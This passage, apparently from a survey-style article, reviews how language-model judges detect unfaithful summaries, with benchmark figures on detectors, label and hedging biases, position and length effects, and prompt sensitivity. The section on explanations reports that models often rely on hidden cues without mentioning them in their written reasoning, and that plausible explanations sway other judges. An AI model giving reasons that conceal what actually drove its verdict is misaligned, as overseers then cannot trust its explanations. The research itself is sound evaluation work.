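Tamber and colleagues also tested seven small detectors fine-tuned for the task. The best, a version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters, averaged 79.4% on the three datasets other than FaithBench when it read whole summaries. GPT-4o averaged 82.4% with Luo's prompt, but Llama 3.3 70B, which is ten times the size of MiniCheck, averaged less than 79.4% with each of the three prompts.

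The same detector scored 55.7% on FaithBench. All seven detectors scored 4 to 14 points higher there when they received one claim at a time instead of a whole summary. Across the four datasets, though, splitting summaries into claims lowered the average score of three detectors, including the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. That fits the earlier finding that splitting helps weak checkers more than strong ones. The way FaithBench's passages were selected complicates the comparison, because it favoured those on which detectors had struggled with whole summaries.

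Vectara's own open detector, HHEM-2.1-Open, has only 110 million parameters, so running it on every answer takes little compute. It averaged 65.8% on whole summaries and 67.1% on claims, and its training data included part of RAGTruth. On FaithBench, it scored 52.6% on whole summaries but 66.7% on claims, higher than GPT-4o's score with any of the three published prompts.

These detectors' rankings of models are less reassuring. Compared with a ranking of ten models by all the errors that annotators marked in FaithBench, FaithJudge reversed 6 of the 45 pairs of models and Vectara's HHEM leaderboard reversed 16. However, the test favours FaithJudge, which judged the same summaries as the annotators. The HHEM leaderboard used a larger set of articles, on which the true order may differ.

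Vectara has nonetheless kept HHEM for its main leaderboard. It relaunched the leaderboard in November 2025 with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens and a commercial version of HHEM, which DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a page about the ranking's software, identifies as HHEM-2.3. To use FaithJudge on these articles, Vectara would have to pay people to mark several summaries of each one. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, a post that is partly an advertisement, describes a classifier as faster than a language-model judge and raises the fair objection that using one language model to assess another risks an "echo chamber".

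The figures for FaithJudge haven't changed since the first version of the paper. The poster for its conference publication in November 2025 still gave 84.0% and 68.8%, with o3-mini-high as the judge. Tamber and colleagues had said they planned to replace that model as stronger ones became available. The comparison between marked examples and a plain prompt is the one most worth repeating with a current judge, because a model that finds most errors unaided would gain less from marked examples.

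## Explanations that justify a verdict already reached, and other biases

When FaithJudge rejected the summary about the chemical plant, it gave three reasons, each of which a reader could check against the article. An explanation is useful for such checks however the judge produced it. But developers also read explanations to learn why a judge reached its verdict, for instance to decide which rule to add to the prompt. For that purpose, a plausible reason is useful only if it led to the verdict.

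### Before or after the verdict

Suppose a judge replies to the Apollo answer, "Unfaithful. Only two of the men landed." The model wrote the verdict first, so the verdict influenced the explanation, not the other way round. If the first word had been "Faithful", the model would probably have defended that instead. The explanation may still be accurate, because the model had the passage available throughout, but this format doesn't guarantee it.

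Reasoning written before the verdict can influence it, but it doesn't have to. The model may already lean towards "unfaithful" after reading the prompt and then write reasons to support that verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reviews earlier evidence of this. Turpin and colleagues found that models often relied on hidden cues in a prompt but left them out of their written reasoning. Later work at Anthropic found that reasoning models also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

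One way to test whether a judge's reasoning affects its verdict is to interrupt the reasoning and ask for the verdict early. If the verdict is already settled after the first sentence, the rest of the reasoning didn't produce it. When Chegini and colleagues interrupted a judge this way, its confidence rose gradually, so the reasoning probably contributed in those cases.

### The same summaries with different labels

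If a judge prefers a summary labelled as a language model's work, the label may have swayed it, or the summary may simply be better. Tapwal and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by changing only the labels. For each document, one language model wrote two paraphrases with the same content. The judge then picked the better one or declared a tie, under five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
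- **Truth:** summary 1 carries the label of a language model and summary 2 that of an older summarizing program. (The name is misleading here, since a language model wrote both.)
- **Flip:** the two labels change places.
- **Placebo:** the labels look credible but contain no information.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge decides with the Flip labels, then sees the Truth labels and can revise its verdict.

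The five judges were open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows how many times in 1,000 comparisons each chose summary 1 when prompted for a verdict followed by a brief explanation.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
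| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The judges split almost evenly without labels, but three of them chose summary 1 every time when the Truth labels were added. Any merits of summary 1 that they cited in their explanations can't account for this change, because the summary had the same merits without labels.

It is less clear what the judges were responding to. If they had relied on the language-model label, they should have switched to summary 2 when the labels were swapped, but all five still chose summary 1 at least 75% of the time. Perhaps labels of any kind made them favour summary 1, or the swap didn't work as intended. The paper's definitions are inconsistent about which summary the flipped labels favour.

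The evidence about the explanations is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues compared explanations for the same verdict with and without flipped labels, using the formula (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, which gives 0 for identical texts. They report differences of 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations. But two unrelated texts, with a similarity of zero, would score only 0.5. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should score well below that, so the measurement probably contains an error.

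### Collecting evidence before choosing

The researchers also tried two other prompts. One told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The other, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, had the judge write notes with quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone, and only then choose.

With the Truth labels, the share of choices going to summary 1 rose by 29 to 49 points with the ordinary prompt, by 55 to 71 points with the criteria prompt and by at most 1 point with the evidence-first prompt. The criteria prompt may not be as harmful as this suggests. With the ordinary prompt, judges already chose summary 1 about half the time, so that share could rise by only about 50 points, whereas the criteria prompt started with many ties, which left more room for an increase. The published criteria prompt also puts the verdict before the explanation, although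 the paper describes the notes as coming first, so it isn't a fair test of chain-of-thought prompting.

The evidence-first result is more encouraging, but with that prompt the judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties. That was reasonable for these summaries, since two people checked 100 pairs and each called more than 90 of them ties. But a judge that calls nearly everything a tie is hard to sway, and the paper doesn't show how often judges would notice a real difference with this prompt.

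In the reveal-after condition, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the ordinary prompt and 5% to 22% with the evidence-first prompt. Some of the changes may have come from asking the judges again, an effect the researchers didn't test separately.

These results come from comparing two summaries, not from checking one answer against a passage. A faithfulness prompt could still use the idea by requiring the judge to quote the relevant part of the passage before its verdict. For the last sentence of the Apollo answer, the judge would quote "Armstrong and Aldrin landed on the Moon". Even if the quotation did not affect the verdict, a reader could check it against the source.

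### Good arguments for wrong verdicts

The benchmark *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026) examined whether judges' reasons fitted their own verdicts and whether those verdicts agreed with human preferences. People and 12 judge models compared pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Because the benchmark measures preferences between answers, its results may not carry over to faithfulness.

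In one part of the study, annotators read judges' rationales without seeing the answers and decided which answer each rationale supported. When the judge's verdict differed from the human preference, the annotators identified the judge's choice from 87% of the rationales and the human choice from 2%. The rationales thus fitted the verdicts even when the verdicts were wrong, though some of these verdicts may be defensible because only one annotator labelled each pair before a review. In 2023, by contrast, Laban and colleagues found correct verdicts accompanied by wrong explanations.

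Asking for a rationale before the verdict didn't reliably improve the verdict. When judges assessed each criterion in a separate call, giving a rationale first lowered macro F1 by 1.5 points on average and by 4.6 points for truthfulness, the criterion closest to faithfulness. When they assessed all five criteria in one call, it raised macro F1 by 1.4 points. Most of that gain came from three weak judges that gave valid verdicts more often, while six of the other nine did worse.

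A convincing reason can also mislead another judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that read both images and text. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12.5 to 13.8 points. Of the answers a judge had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, 36% to 39% were accepted when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text did not support the answer. If the same happens in faithfulness checks, a second judge should give its verdict before seeing the first judge's reasons.

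### Hedged and confident answers

How confident an answer sounds can affect the verdict too. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I am confident" to answers that people had marked correct or incorrect. The judges saw a question, a reference answer and the answer to assess, and replied yes or no. The table shows the percentage of 844 correct answers that each judge accepted.

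| Judge | Original | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

Hedging lowered acceptance for every judge, and confident wording didn't raise it for any of them. GPT-4o also rejected more of the incorrect answers when they were hedged (88.6% against 82.1%), so hedging made it stricter in general.

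GPT-4-turbo's results on the two underlying datasets follow the usual pattern, although the paper describes the model as an exception that preferred answers with such phrases. The paper's main table appears to have swapped the model's figures for correct and incorrect answers. The row above combines the two datasets.

The wording barely affected people's accuracy, which was 87.3% on the original and confident versions of 100 answers and 87.0% on the hedged versions. Some hedges do change an answer's meaning, though. The list of hedges includes "seems unlikely" and "I don't know", and a judge could reasonably object to an answer that contains either.

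Lee and colleagues tested two remedies on Llama-3-70B. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when the correct answer was hedged and the incorrect answer had no added phrase.

| Prompt | One answer | Pair of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| Warning about such phrases | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| Chain-of-thought | 13.6 | 7.7 |

They conclude that both remedies help, but this is true only when the judge compares pairs of answers. When it judged a single answer, which is closer to a faithfulness check, reasoning made the loss more than four times as large. The warning was only that the phrases "may be deceiving", which could make a judge more suspicious of hedged answers instead of less.

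A more detailed rule might work better, though this study didn't test one. It could tell the judge to ignore remarks about the writer's own confidence but check whether the answer states a claim more strongly than the source does. It shouldn't tell the judge to ignore all hedges, because dropping "reportedly" from a claim about a chemical can make a summary unfaithful.

### Position and length in the first tests

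Researchers first measured position and length bias by having judges compare two answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, showed judges two similar answers, then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first 75.0% of the time. Adding three labelled examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%.

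To test whether judges prefer longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of every item. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

Position bias hasn't disappeared. In *PRIMEAPE*, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 87% of their verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped, but Qwen2.5-7B kept only 31%. The usual remedy is to run the comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. Mikhailov and colleagues measured position bias only with prompts that didn't request a rationale, so their results don't show whether reasoning reduces it.

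### Order and length with a single answer

A faithfulness check may involve only one answer, but the possible verdicts are still listed in some order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Yuzheng Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated a list of five score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each place. A judge without position bias would choose each place 20% of the time. On summaries from SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, while GPT-OSS-120B chose the places almost equally often.

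Five of the six judges showed a stronger bias with two options than with five. Gemma-3-27B's published score implies that it chose one of the two positions about 59% of the time. A prompt that always offers "faithful" before "unfaithful" could therefore change the verdict in some doubtful cases. However, the judges were rating quality, and faithfulness was only one of the four qualities they rated on SummEval.

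Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced the bias by only 1%, and asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by only 8%. The ordinary prompt already asked for written feedback before the score, so the 8% is the effect of making the reasoning more structured. Adding worked reference points for both ends of the scale cut the bias by 34%. Averaging over several random orders also helped the strongly biased judges agree with people, and three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

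The order of questions also affects scores. When a single prompt asked for several scores, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale. A judge asked about faithfulness and completeness together might score faithfulness differently depending on which came first.

The position of the evidence in the source may also bias a judge. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested this with GPT-4o as the faithfulness judge. They rearranged the source documents or sections so that the ones most similar to the summary came first, in the middle or last. The largest change in balanced accuracy from the original order was between 2.4 and 7.8 points, depending on the dataset.

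Averaged over the five datasets, accuracy was about 61.7% with the key documents in the middle, compared with 63.3% with them first and 63.1% with them last. The difference was small, and the pattern varied. The largest change was on 90 news summaries, where accuracy rose from 52.2% to 60.0% when the key documents came first.

Wan and colleagues recommend checking each document separately and keeping the highest score, which removes the effect of document order. Across all eight of their datasets, this was almost as accurate as giving the judge all the documents at once (63.3% against 64.1%). As with the single passages at TREC, the method can fail when the support for a statement is spread across documents. It also changes what the judge reads, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning or guidelines would help.

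Length bias is harder to assess, because long answers contain more errors. In one dataset examined in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share of a model's answers that contained a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. A judge that flags long answers more often may therefore be right. To show bias, researchers would have to compare long and short answers with the same human label.

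*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) found only a weak correlation (0.173) between a judge's errors and answer length. The judge's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 across four length groups, with no steady decline. It fell to 0.80 for the longest tenth of answers, but there were only 31 of them. Most of the answers were under 200 characters, so these results are weak evidence about long RAG answers, on which Li and colleagues found that judges agreed less with people.

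Comparisons of two summaries provide some evidence on remedies for length bias. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, the judges' choices shifted towards it by 4 to 11 points with the ordinary prompt, 9 to 14 with the list of criteria and at most 2 with the evidence-first prompt.

For much longer texts, guidelines have had mixed results. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested how well models judge the quality of texts averaging more than 9,000 tokens. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, adding a rubric raised accuracy on one set of research reports from 47.3% to 71.0%, but lowered it on the content of scientific surveys from 32.9% to 20.3%. Without a rubric, turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode lowered its average accuracy from 54.6% to 49.8%. Because the study tested judgments of quality and didn't isolate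 the effect of length, it is only indirect evidence about length bias in faithfulness checks.

### Different prompts, different winners

The prompt can also change which judge looks best. Mikhailov and colleagues ranked their 12 judges with three prompts that differed in wording and format, none of which asked for a rationale. Across seven languages and five criteria, the same judge came first with all three prompts in only 4 of the 35 combinations. For naturalness and overall quality, no judge came first with all three prompts in any language.

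Chance probably explains some of this, since several judges had similar scores and each language other than English had at most 200 comparisons. But the rankings also changed below first place. The average Kendall's tau between two prompts' rankings was 0.59, and it fell to 0.47 without the three judges that often failed to give a valid verdict and stayed near the bottom. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.47 means that two prompts ranked about a quarter of the pairs of judges in opposite orders.
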